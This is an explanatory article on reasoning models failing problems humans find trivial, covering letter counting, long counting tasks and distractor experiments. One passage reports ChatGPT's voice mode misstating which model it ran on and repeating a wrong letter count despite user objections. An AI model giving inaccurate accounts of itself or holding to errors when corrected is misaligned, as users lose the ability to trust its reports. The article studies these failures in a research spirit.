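# Reasoning model failures on problems humans find trivial

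## What is a reasoning model, and what makes a problem trivial?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Two years later the company published an AI-made, computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. That same autumn, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) showed current models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those at the front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from more than one company got it wrong.

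### How reasoning models work

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks often several letters long. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. The model receives each token as a list of numbers, not as letters. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

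A language model does a limited amount of computation each time it runs, so a model that answers at once has little room for intermediate work. In a chain of thought, the model writes down partial results, which become part of its input so that later steps can use them. Researchers found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to produce such steps. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of that trick.

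With o1 the chain of thought moved from the prompt into the training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A much fuller account of such training came four months later from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a base model and set it questions in mathematics, programming and logic, with 16 attempts at each. A simple program marked the attempts. A mathematical answer earned a reward if it matched the known answer, and code earned one if it passed a set of tests. There was a further reward for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. Training then compared each attempt with the other 15:

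A_i = (r_i − mean of all 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of all 16 rewards)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i, its "advantage", determines whether training makes that attempt more or less probable. Suppose a right answer gets 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, none is better than average, so the rewards for that question don't change the model. The rewards also didn't penalize length, so a correct answer after 5,000 tokens got as much as one after 50.

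This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an improvement on earlier training that depended on human feedback. The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, which is one reason it has so often been applied to mathematics and code.

This training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer during training, although nobody had programmed that in. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. On the same competition, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 and 12% for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. Non-reasoning models answer without such a chain of thought, and a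 reasoning model with thinking switched off counts as one too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, credited most of that year's progress to longer runs of this kind of training.

A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces and showed users a summary written by the model. People outside the company can therefore more easily find the step where an answer went wrong if they use a model with open traces, such as DeepSeek-R1.

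o1 scored higher on the AIME when it was given more computation while answering. Developers have since let users adjust how long a model thinks before it answers, through a setting called reasoning effort, which is either a label such as "low" or "high" or a budget in tokens. The labels mean different things at different companies. On the questions of Kelly and colleagues, with both models set to "xhigh", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 thinking tokens and Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 9,852. The two companies count tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. At "low", the reported number of thinking tokens for Gemini 4 Argon was zero.

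### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Jaggedness is an uneven capability profile, in which a system succeeds at tasks people find hard but fails at tasks people find easy. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace the idea, which predates the term, to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took machines relatively little computation while basic perception took a great deal.

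*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) used the word "jagged" to describe the irregular line between tasks that suit a model and tasks beyond it. The paper reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with access completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On another task, chosen because it lay beyond the model, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard.

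Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" on July 25, 2024. His example was a model that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied within minutes to point out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reprints the exchange and concludes that the 2023 paper probably inspired the coinage. Both terms predate o1 and described non-reasoning models. Whether they fit reasoning models equally well is an empirical question.

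The failures are surprising because we are used to inferring one ability from another, which works well for people. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one human skill often predicts similar skills. An adult who can do calculus can almost certainly count mugs, but the same inference is unreliable for a language model.

Morris and colleagues turn the idea into a number. For each task i, take the model's score x_i, the human average μ_i and the human standard deviation σ_i, and compute

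z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

This gives the model's distance from the average person, in units of how much people differ. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across tasks, after cutting off extreme ones so that a single superhuman score cannot dominate the result. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 units above the human average on the 2025 AIME and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. A model that trailed people by the same margin on every task would be weak but not jagged, so its index would be zero. The definition uses people as the reference, and whether they are a fair one is debatable.

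### How studies decide that a problem is trivial

A human-trivial problem is one that most adults solve quickly without special knowledge. Studies establish this in different ways, some with much stronger evidence than others.

Often a problem is called trivial simply because the author judges it to be. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited each of 97 well-known puzzles by hand until the answer seemed obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some skill. In the edited version there are 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. This method takes little effort, and readers can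 check the questions for themselves. But an author who already knows the answer cannot easily judge how obvious it is, and many adults might need a while to solve even the edited chameleon puzzle. Kelly and colleagues tested 315 questions that had passed their own review for simplicity, and on about a fifth of them, fewer than three of four people answered correctly.

A measured human score is better evidence. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, which tests the reading of analog clocks, lists a human baseline of 90.7%. Such a score still depends on who took the test and under what conditions, since people make more mistakes without a calculator or a word counter.

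For some problems, the length of the shortest solution measures difficulty without human judges. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) used the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He trained a small language model from scratch on a million solved examples, each starting from a random arrangement. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. But given a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to shift a tile that could not move. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

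Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. The chance that one lies within 20 moves of the solution is about one in three million, so a million random starting boards probably included none, leaving the model unfamiliar with easy boards. This clearly shows that a system can be good at hard cases and bad at easy ones, when difficulty is measured by the number of moves to the solution. It is weaker evidence about o1 and its successors, because Bhatia's model only imitated solutions and wrote no reasoning trace. Solution length is also a poor guide to difficulty outside puzzles of this kind, since some three-line mathematical proofs took decades to find.

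Calling a problem "trivial" seldom means that everyone solves it. ClockBench reports that people misread roughly one clock in ten. Morris and colleagues report a human average of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles researchers often present as easy for people. Kelly and colleagues asked four people to list the capital letters in a sentence, and three left one out or added one. A single wrong answer from a model is therefore weak evidence of a weakness specific to models. A failure rate well above the human one, or the same mistake repeated over many attempts, is stronger evidence.

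### Trivial and tedious problems

Much of the literature on "easy" problems concerns tedious tasks, in which each step is simple but there are very many steps. Counting four mugs is trivial, whereas counting every "the", "of" and "and" in a 2,000-word article is tedious, and most people who tried it by eye would get at least one total wrong.

If a solver gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, it succeeds about 90% of the time on a ten-step task and about 13% of the time on a 200-step task, even though the longer task is no harder to understand.

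Malek and colleagues built a set of tasks around this effect, with adjustable settings such as the length of a paragraph or the number of cities on a journey. One task was to count several different words in a passage at once. With six words to count in passages of at least 150 words, o1 produced the right counts for 95% of the test items when it had five tries at each. With three or more words to count in passages of at least 2,000 words, it fell below 40%. The researchers say the tasks became more tedious but not more difficult, and suspect that the models miss a piece of information or make a mistake in an intermediate step. This is a limitation for anyone who needs a long document processed correctly. But it doesn't show that o1 is worse than people, who would tire of the same task, and it is a different kind of failure from miscounting four mugs.

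### Which model was tested, and was thinking switched on?

Every result about easy failures needs these two questions put to it, because reports often leave the answers out or bury them.

Comparisons between an AI success and an AI failure often involve two different systems. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of the university's annual AI Index, sets a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad beside a score of 50.6% on reading clocks. Google's Gemini Deep Think won the medal, but the report credits the clock score only to "the top model", so the comparison is evidence about the state of the field and much weaker evidence about the profile of any one system. Product names can mislead in the same way, because one product may run several models. Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, far weaker than those available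 in text, so a recording of voice mode failing a simple question is not evidence about OpenAI's best reasoning model.

Many models can also run with or without thinking. Malek and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking off, so its scores in their study belong with those of non-reasoning models. Thinking can raise or lower scores substantially. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55.0% correctly on single attempts without thinking and 83.8% at high effort. On the ClockBench leaderboard, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that answers directly read 39.4% of the clocks correctly, and the version trained to think first read 14.4%.

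## Can reasoning models count letters and items?

In 2024, even the largest language models often answered "two" when people asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The question became the standard example of models failing at an easy task. The task fits on one line, so it is also easy to see what a chain of thought changes.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

A person looking at the word "strawberry" sees ten letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives numbers for these pieces instead of their letters, so it has to have learned from its training text that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two. To answer immediately, it has to recall all three facts and add them up before it writes its first token, without being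 able to write down a subtotal.

The model also has to learn the same spelling many times, because the way a word is split into tokens changes with capital letters, spaces and punctuation. A short table of ways to write "strawberry" in the paper by Rabe and colleagues involves 22 different tokens.

A model that reasons first can spell the word out, so that each letter becomes a token of its own, and keep a count as it goes:

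| Token | Letters written out | Running count of r's |
|---|---|---|
| str | s, t, r | 0, 0, 1 |
| aw | a, w | 1, 1 |
| berry | b, e, r, r, y | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 |

At each step, the model needs only the next letter and the previous count, which it has just written. After the last letter, it can copy the final count as its answer.

The spelling still comes from memory, so the procedure can go wrong at the start. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reproduces a reasoning trace that opens by calling "strawberry" an eight-letter word. The model then spells it "s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r" and counts nine letters. Next it spells the word correctly but still gives nine as the length. It reaches the correct count of ten only when it numbers the letters. Even then, it returns to its first guess of eight, which it never worked out, and raises the possibility that the word has no y.

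### Is tokenization the cause?

Most people blame tokenization for the strawberry error. In October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1, Xu and Ma tested that explanation and two others in *LLM The Genius Paradox*. Among other things, they asked models how often a given letter occurs in each of 500 randomly chosen English words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and eight open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. The paper treats these questions as trivial for people but gives no human score.

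Xu and Ma found that separating the letters in a word did not noticeably improve counting across the models. They put spaces, dashes or commas between the letters and, in a separate test, forced the tokenizer to make every letter a token. Both changes should have helped if the models miscount because tokens hide the letters.

The second explanation was that models see too little text written letter by letter. To test it, the researchers gave models film reviews and tweets spelled out this way and asked whether the writer's feelings were positive or negative, or which emotion the text expressed. Accuracy dropped only a little. The third explanation came from a theoretical result about the transformer, the network design behind these models. The result ties a transformer's ability to count letters to the length of the lists of numbers it works with, so words with more distinct letters should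 be harder. Models did no worse on such words, although their accuracy fell as words grew beyond ten letters.

Xu and Ma rejected all three explanations, which goes further than their tests allow. A model that receives ten separate letters and must answer at once still has to count them in a single step. The first test therefore shows that access to separate letters is not enough for accurate counting, but lack of access may still contribute to errors. The second test is weaker, because a model can recognise the word "terrible" in a spelled-out review without keeping track of how many r's it has.

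Reasoning helped most. Every reasoning method the researchers tried beat asking for the number directly, and GPT-4o came close to 100% when prompted to work through the question first. Models given extra training on mathematics or code counted no better than the general models they came from, though the code models solved the tasks when told to write a Python program. Training Llama 3 on letter counting raised its score on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its score on counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, so it had apparently learned something narrower than counting.

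Later studies disagree about how much tokenization matters. *CharBench* (2025), a much larger set of letter-level questions, found only a weak link between how a word splits into tokens and whether a model counts its letters correctly. The word's length and the true count mattered more. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gives tokenization a larger role. It tested eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, about 1.9 letters per token against 3.2 for English, so the letters are less hidden. Most comparisons showed no significant difference between the two kinds of input, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did, the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity with the word were the deciding factor.

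The same study found a steeper drop in accuracy when models without thinking had to give the number of letters in an English word. They were right 97.7% of the time if the word was a single token and 46.2% if it took six or more. This drop is harder to interpret because words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and length is what *CharBench* found to matter. The high score on one-token words also shows that models can often count letters correctly without receiving them as separate tokens.

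The most direct evidence that missing spelling information contributes to letter-counting errors comes from Rabe and colleagues, who trained pairs of small models that were identical except that one model in each pair received some information about each token's spelling. In the largest pair, this raised accuracy on counting a letter in a word from 12.6% to 27.4%. Missing spelling information is therefore part of the cause, but the model that received it still got nearly three-quarters of the answers wrong. The models also had to do the counting, and they had no chain of thought.

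### Letters and words in a paragraph

Malek and colleagues tested counting in Wikipedia paragraphs rather than single words. In one task, models had to count how often a single character occurs, and in a second, how often each word on a list occurs. Each score covers 20 questions, and a question counts as solved if any of five attempts is right.

| Model | One character, 50+ words | One character, 150+ words | One word, 150+ words | Six words, 150+ words |
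|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| o3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o (non-reasoning) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking off) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The first four rows are reasoning models, and their scores on counting characters range from perfect to almost zero. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering without thinking, beat two of them. With 20 questions, the difference between 0.05 and 0.15 could easily be chance, but the gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is far too large for that. o3 is newer than o1 but scored lower, clearly so on the longer paragraphs. Reasoning training alone therefore doesn't make a model count letters reliably. It lets the model carry out the strawberry procedure, but a 100-word paragraph has around 500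 letters, and the model has to continue the procedure through all of them.

Outsiders can only guess why o1 did and DeepSeek-R1 didn't. DeepSeek rewarded right answers to questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and none of those rewards required copying out a paragraph letter by letter. OpenAI has not published what tasks o1 was trained on, and it hides the raw traces, so outsiders cannot check whether o1 spelled the paragraphs out. Some of DeepSeek-R1's low scores may also come from the way the study ran the model or read its answers. On a task of choosing the negation of a logical formula from four options, it scored 0.15 on the simplest formulas, which is worse than guessing, and 0.82 on the most complex ones that used the same kind of names, which would be an odd pattern if the model really lacked the ability. But it scored 0.95 with the same set-up when counting a single word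 in the shorter paragraphs, so any such problem can't have affected every counting question.

All the models except o1 were far better at counting how often a word occurs in a paragraph than how often a character does, which Malek and colleagues take as a sign that tokenization affects the results. A common word is usually a single token, which the model can recognise directly. But a typical letter also occurs many more times in a paragraph than a typical word, so the models had to count higher in the character task.

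Counting six words at once requires tracking more counts, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped to the level of the non-reasoning models or below. o1 and o3 still scored 0.95 or above, although o1 failed on the much longer passages described earlier. The researchers judged these tasks easy for people but did not measure human performance.

### Lists of identical items

Tests that use ordinary letters and words don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the text and how much from the counting. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) used a task that involved little besides counting. They gave 205 models a row of identical letters ("a, a, a, a") and asked how many there were. The models had no tools and were told to return only a single integer. Each test started with one item and moved to longer and longer rows, up to a maximum of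 3,000 items.

A model's "counting capacity" is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. It is not the length of the first mistake, because nearly all the models made an isolated slip and then went on to answer longer rows correctly. To find the boundary, Dai and Fan try every possible cut in the record. Suppose a model has answered n rows, and the cut comes after the kth. Let c₁ be the number of exact answers up to the cut and c₂ the number after it, so that the two success rates are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k). The log-likelihood of the record is then

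ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The capacity is the length at the cut that maximizes ℓ(k), provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. If two rates do not fit the record clearly better than one, the researchers report only a lower bound.

The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond the boundary, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% within a range one-tenth the size of the capacity. Newer models were only slightly better. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the amount of text they could take in grew about 80-fold.

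Many of the models can run with thinking on or off, which allows a fair comparison. Across 77 such pairs the median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with thinking on. Some examples:

| Model | Capacity, thinking off | Capacity, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
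| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Results from repeated tests of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so most of the gaps within a row mean little. The fall from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 is much larger. The choice of symbols also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 managed 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

Chain of thought helps models count the letters in "strawberry" but does little here, because identical items give the written count nothing to refer to. In a spelled-out word, most letters differ from their neighbours, and the word's ending is already known. In a row of 90 a's, nothing distinguishes the 61st from the 62nd. A model can write "61, 62, 63", but nothing in the row shows which item it has reached or when to stop. Dai and Fan tested this explanation with tasks of similar length in which every step has a name. In one, each word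 in a shuffled list points to another word, and the model has to follow the chain to its end. Claude Sonnet 5, which loses count at about 90 items, could follow nearly 300 links, so the length of the step-by-step work was evidently not the obstacle.

The models' reasoning traces fit this account. The researchers collected 697 traces that ended in failure and sorted them with the help of a language model using a fixed rubric. In 434 of them, the visible reasoning did not lead to the number the model gave. In the most common failure, found in 247 traces, the model wrote out the row again, or a numbered list, and answered with the number where its own copy stopped. In 125 of those, it stopped at a round number. In another 140 traces, the model repeated the count until the token budget ran out. In 57, it named a number before counting, and every later "check" gave the same number.

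The traces behind correct answers could look similar. One model stopped counting a row of 198 items at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198", and gave the right answer. The number must have come from somewhere other than the written count. But some companies release only a summary of the trace, so a missing step may be in the hidden original. The figure of 434 is therefore better evidence about what a user can check than about what the model computed.

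Tests of the models' internal activity suggest that some information about the count is present but doesn't reach the answer. Dai and Fan could estimate the count from activity in the early layers of six open models, even somewhat past the boundary, where the final layers no longer turned it into a correct answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about letters in words. The small non-reasoning models it tested did little better than guessing, and several answered "1" almost every time, although their early layers held information about the correct count.

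How trivial this task is depends on the conditions. Dai and Fan assume that a person with a pencil could keep counting without limit, but they did not test anyone. A person who can tick off each item would have no trouble with 50, and neither does a model that can run a program. A person counting by eye might well lose their place.

### The "seventeen" recording and current models

In September 2026, a letter-counting error went viral again. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a clip in which a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". ChatGPT said three, but the correct answer is four. It then spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and repeated that there were three. Husk objected several times, but ChatGPT did not change its answer.

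The voice mode had also wrongly described its model as GPT-6. An OpenAI employee told Husk that voice mode ran on an older model called GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so in the clip. Husk asked why a user's objection did not trigger the handover, and the employee agreed that this was a good point.

So the clip is not evidence about GPT-6, but it illustrates that spelling out a word helps little if the model doesn't count the letters as it goes. The model answered first and then listed the letters without a running total, much as in the traces where a model named a number and then confirmed it. Users also couldn't tell from the conversation which model was answering.

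Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that leading text models answered the original strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but that small changes could still produce errors. Gemini failed when "strawberry" was misspelled with an extra r and followed by a confusing remark in brackets. Other misspelled words and made-up words also caused errors. The evidence consists of screenshots from a few attempts to make the models fail, so it gives no failure rate, and a product name such as "ChatGPT 5" doesn't show whether the model reasoned before answering. The researchers also present signs that developers have trained recent models on the strawberry question specifically. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

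In October 2026, Larni and colleagues reported accuracy scores, though only for open models of moderate size. With thinking on, the models gave the correct length for every single-token English word and for 75% of words with six or more tokens. Without thinking, accuracy on the latter was the 46.2% already mentioned, but the two groups contained partly different models, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to thinking. Among three Qwen3.5 models, all tested without thinking and with four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on word and string lengths rose with model size, from 69.8% for the smallest to 95.8% for the largest.

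Thinking made no consistent difference on other letter tasks. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same with and without thinking on the four easiest. At recognizing palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking when the prompt contained no examples (95.5% against 91.9%) and worse when it contained four (88.6% against 95.2%). The hardest task was to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a document of several hundred words, which few people could do by eye, and the best model got 6.75% right.

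Larni and colleagues tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so their scores don't show how GPT-6 would do on the same words.

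## Why do irrelevant details make a model miscount two objects?

A model has many chances to lose its place when it counts the letters in a paragraph or the items in a long row. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions that leave almost no room for that error. Each prompt starts by naming the only two objects to count, and the answer is always 2. Several reasoning models still made more mistakes when they thought for longer.

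### Two objects and up to five distractors

A typical prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. One to five distractors, details with no bearing on the answer, appear in between. The researchers give an example in their Alignment Forum post, also called *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. You don't know what type of apple or orange you have, but a friend's riddle says there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The correct answer is still two, because the probability concerns only the types of fruit.

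Half of the questions use mathematical statements like this one as distractors, and the other half use snippets of Python code that seem to offer another way of counting. Each half has 2,500 questions, 500 for each number of distractors.

The researchers varied the length of thinking in two set-ups. In the "controlled" one, they chose how long the models should think. For Claude and the open models, the prompt gave a token budget, a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and an instruction in capital letters to use the whole budget. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. Models thought for longer when the budget was larger, but not in proportion, so the graphs show accuracy against the number of tokens the models actually wrote.

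In the "natural" set-up, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and mentioned no budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked each question's answers by length, then grouped answers of the same rank. The 500 questions with five distractors therefore give five groups of 500 answers. Every group contains the same questions, so a lower score for the longest answers can't come from harder questions. It could still come from confusion that made the model both think longer and answer wrongly, as a reader objected in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

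### Which models lost accuracy?

With little or no thinking, the models answered nearly all the questions with mathematical distractors correctly. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90%, both when the researchers set its thinking budget and when it chose how long to think. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most steeply. When it chose how long to think, its accuracy on questions with five distractors was about 70% for its shortest answers and about 30% for its longest. Its accuracy did not fall like this when the researchers set the budget.

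The table shows what happened to accuracy as thinking got longer, for all nine models with mathematical distractors:

| Models | Budget set by the researchers | Model free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | fell | fell |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no clear trend | fell |
| Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | rose at first, then levelled off | fell |
| o4-mini | rose | fell |
| o3-mini, o3 | flat | flat, or slightly down for o3 |

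The errors can't come only from the instruction to spend thousands of tokens on two pieces of fruit, which might make a person look for a catch too. More of the models lost accuracy when they chose the length of their reasoning themselves. In a third prompt, the researchers gave the model a budget but told it that it didn't have to use it all, and the Claude models still did worse with longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy with just one distractor, while the two Claude 4 models did so only with several.

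DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% may be partly due to compression. The researchers ran a copy of the model that stores its weights in 4 bits each, and they did not compare it with the full version. o3 was much steadier and stayed above 92% even when it was free to choose how long to think. The researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because its traces were shorter than those of Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

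The ranking changed when the distractors were Python code. Claude Opus 4 dropped from nearly 100% to about 80% when the researchers set the reasoning budget, and by less when they did not. DeepSeek-R1 barely changed. o3 improved at higher effort settings, but OpenAI's models scored below Claude Opus 4 throughout, even after Claude's score fell. Gema and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's models resist distractors. This fits the results with mathematical distractors but not those with code, where o3 started out worse and longer thinking helped it recover.

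### How a model gets from 2 to 26

The researchers published a trace in which Claude Opus 4 goes wrong. The prompt says that you have a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability about who gave them to you. It also says that a friend thinks it highly unlikely that you have more than 38 games, and highly likely that the number is divisible by 2.

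With thinking off, the model answered 2, but it first wrote several lines of reasoning in its visible answer, even though the prompt had told it not to think. It picked out the statement that you have a board game and a video game, then checked that 2 was even and well below 38. In this example at least, the experiment therefore compares long reasoning with brief reasoning rather than with no reasoning.

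With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the model's reasoning began with the statement that you have "at least 2 games". It soon included a remark that the problem was probably simpler than the reasoning made it, since the prompt might just mean one game of each kind. The next step was about why the percentages were so precise. The model searched for an even number below 38 related to them and found 13 × 2 = 26. It returned to the simple reading once more, labeled the percentages "cryptic", and settled on 26. Its final answer included the explanation that the word "calculate" suggested using the numbers in the prompt and not just counting.

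The model found the right answer and abandoned it at least twice. Gema and colleagues saw the same pattern in other traces from both set-ups, where models got distracted, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. They also found that models try to use every piece of information in the prompt, which longer thinking gives them more time to do.

Using every given number is a useful habit in mathematics, where a solver who ignores one has usually made a mistake. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suggested in *GSM-Symbolic* that models learn this habit from training questions that contain only the information needed for the answer. This is a plausible explanation for reasoning models too, because much of their training consists of mathematics problems. But nobody has tested it directly by training two otherwise identical models, one on problems with only the necessary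 numbers and the other on problems with many unnecessary ones.

This trace shows where the answer came from, unlike many of the traces from the tests with rows of identical letters. But it is only one trace, which the researchers chose as an illustration, and outsiders can't check whether o3's hidden traces go wrong in the same way.

### Questions that look like famous paradoxes

The traces suggested that models judge a question's difficulty partly by its style. To test this, Gema and colleagues wrote 812 questions that imitate paradoxes but are trivial to answer. The birthday paradox, for example, is that there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a group of only 23 share a birthday. In the imitation, there is a 50.7% chance that two people "in a room of n people" share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Google DeepMind put a question like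 this on a recruitment page in February 2025 to catch applicants who were using language models.

The models were much less accurate on these questions than on the fruit questions, scoring roughly 20% to 70% in the researchers' graphs. Reasoning traces often began by naming the paradox ("This problem resembles the Birthday Paradox"), and the model then tried to apply its mathematics. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 again did worse with longer thinking.

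In the controlled set-up, by contrast, accuracy tended to rise with the number of distractors, most clearly for o3. Of the 812 questions, 92 had no distractors, and the rest had one, three, five or seven. The researchers suggest that the extra material makes the paradox harder to recognize, so the model is less likely to recall the famous solution and more likely to read the question it was asked.

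The traces support the first half of this explanation for models whose reasoning is visible, but for o3 the only evidence for it is the pattern of scores. The experiment also lacks a version that disguises the paradox without adding distractors, for example by changing its wording. Such a version would show whether recognition is what matters. The question about rooms is also a trick question. Many people would see through it, but some would probably start working out birthdays, and the paper gives no human score for this set or for the two-object questions.

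### Which distractors do harm?

Not every irrelevant detail confuses a model. Gema and colleagues repeated the two-object test with distractors about cognitive biases, philosophy and the behaviour of language models. One distractor included a wrong answer, in the claim that 90% of models agree with a user who prefers the total to be 4. Accuracy stayed close to perfect at every length of thinking, and the largest drop was about two percentage points.

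The researchers attribute this to the distance between such topics and a counting problem. But Python code did hurt accuracy, and it is hardly closer to counting fruit than a remark about how many items a user would like there to be. An explanation that fits the results at least as well is that probabilities and code give the model something to calculate, while a remark about philosophy does not, and a model that has to produce a long trace can more easily fill it with calculations.

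Longer thinking did no harm on standard tests of school arithmetic either, where accuracy hardly changed however long the models thought. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 three sets of ordinary word problems and the hardest kind of problem from a fourth set, GSM-IC. Each of these GSM-IC problems includes an irrelevant sentence that is on the same topic as the question and contains a number of plausible size. The results are reassuring about ordinary questions, but the test is weaker than it looks because the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on these problems, less than they wrote about the two objects. The irrelevant sentences were also easy to understand, whereas the mathematical distractors in the two-object test were harder than the question.

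Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, studied distraction on a much larger scale. They took 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets, which cover finding facts in documents, reasoning, social bias and attitudes to being shut down, and the use of tools. Each model answered every question on its own and then with three kinds of irrelevant material placed before it: random documents, random conversations between other users and a chatbot, and "hard negatives", which are texts that look relevant to the question but don't help to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the hard negatives. The researchers removed any that changed the right answer or gave it away. These are the average scores:

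| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
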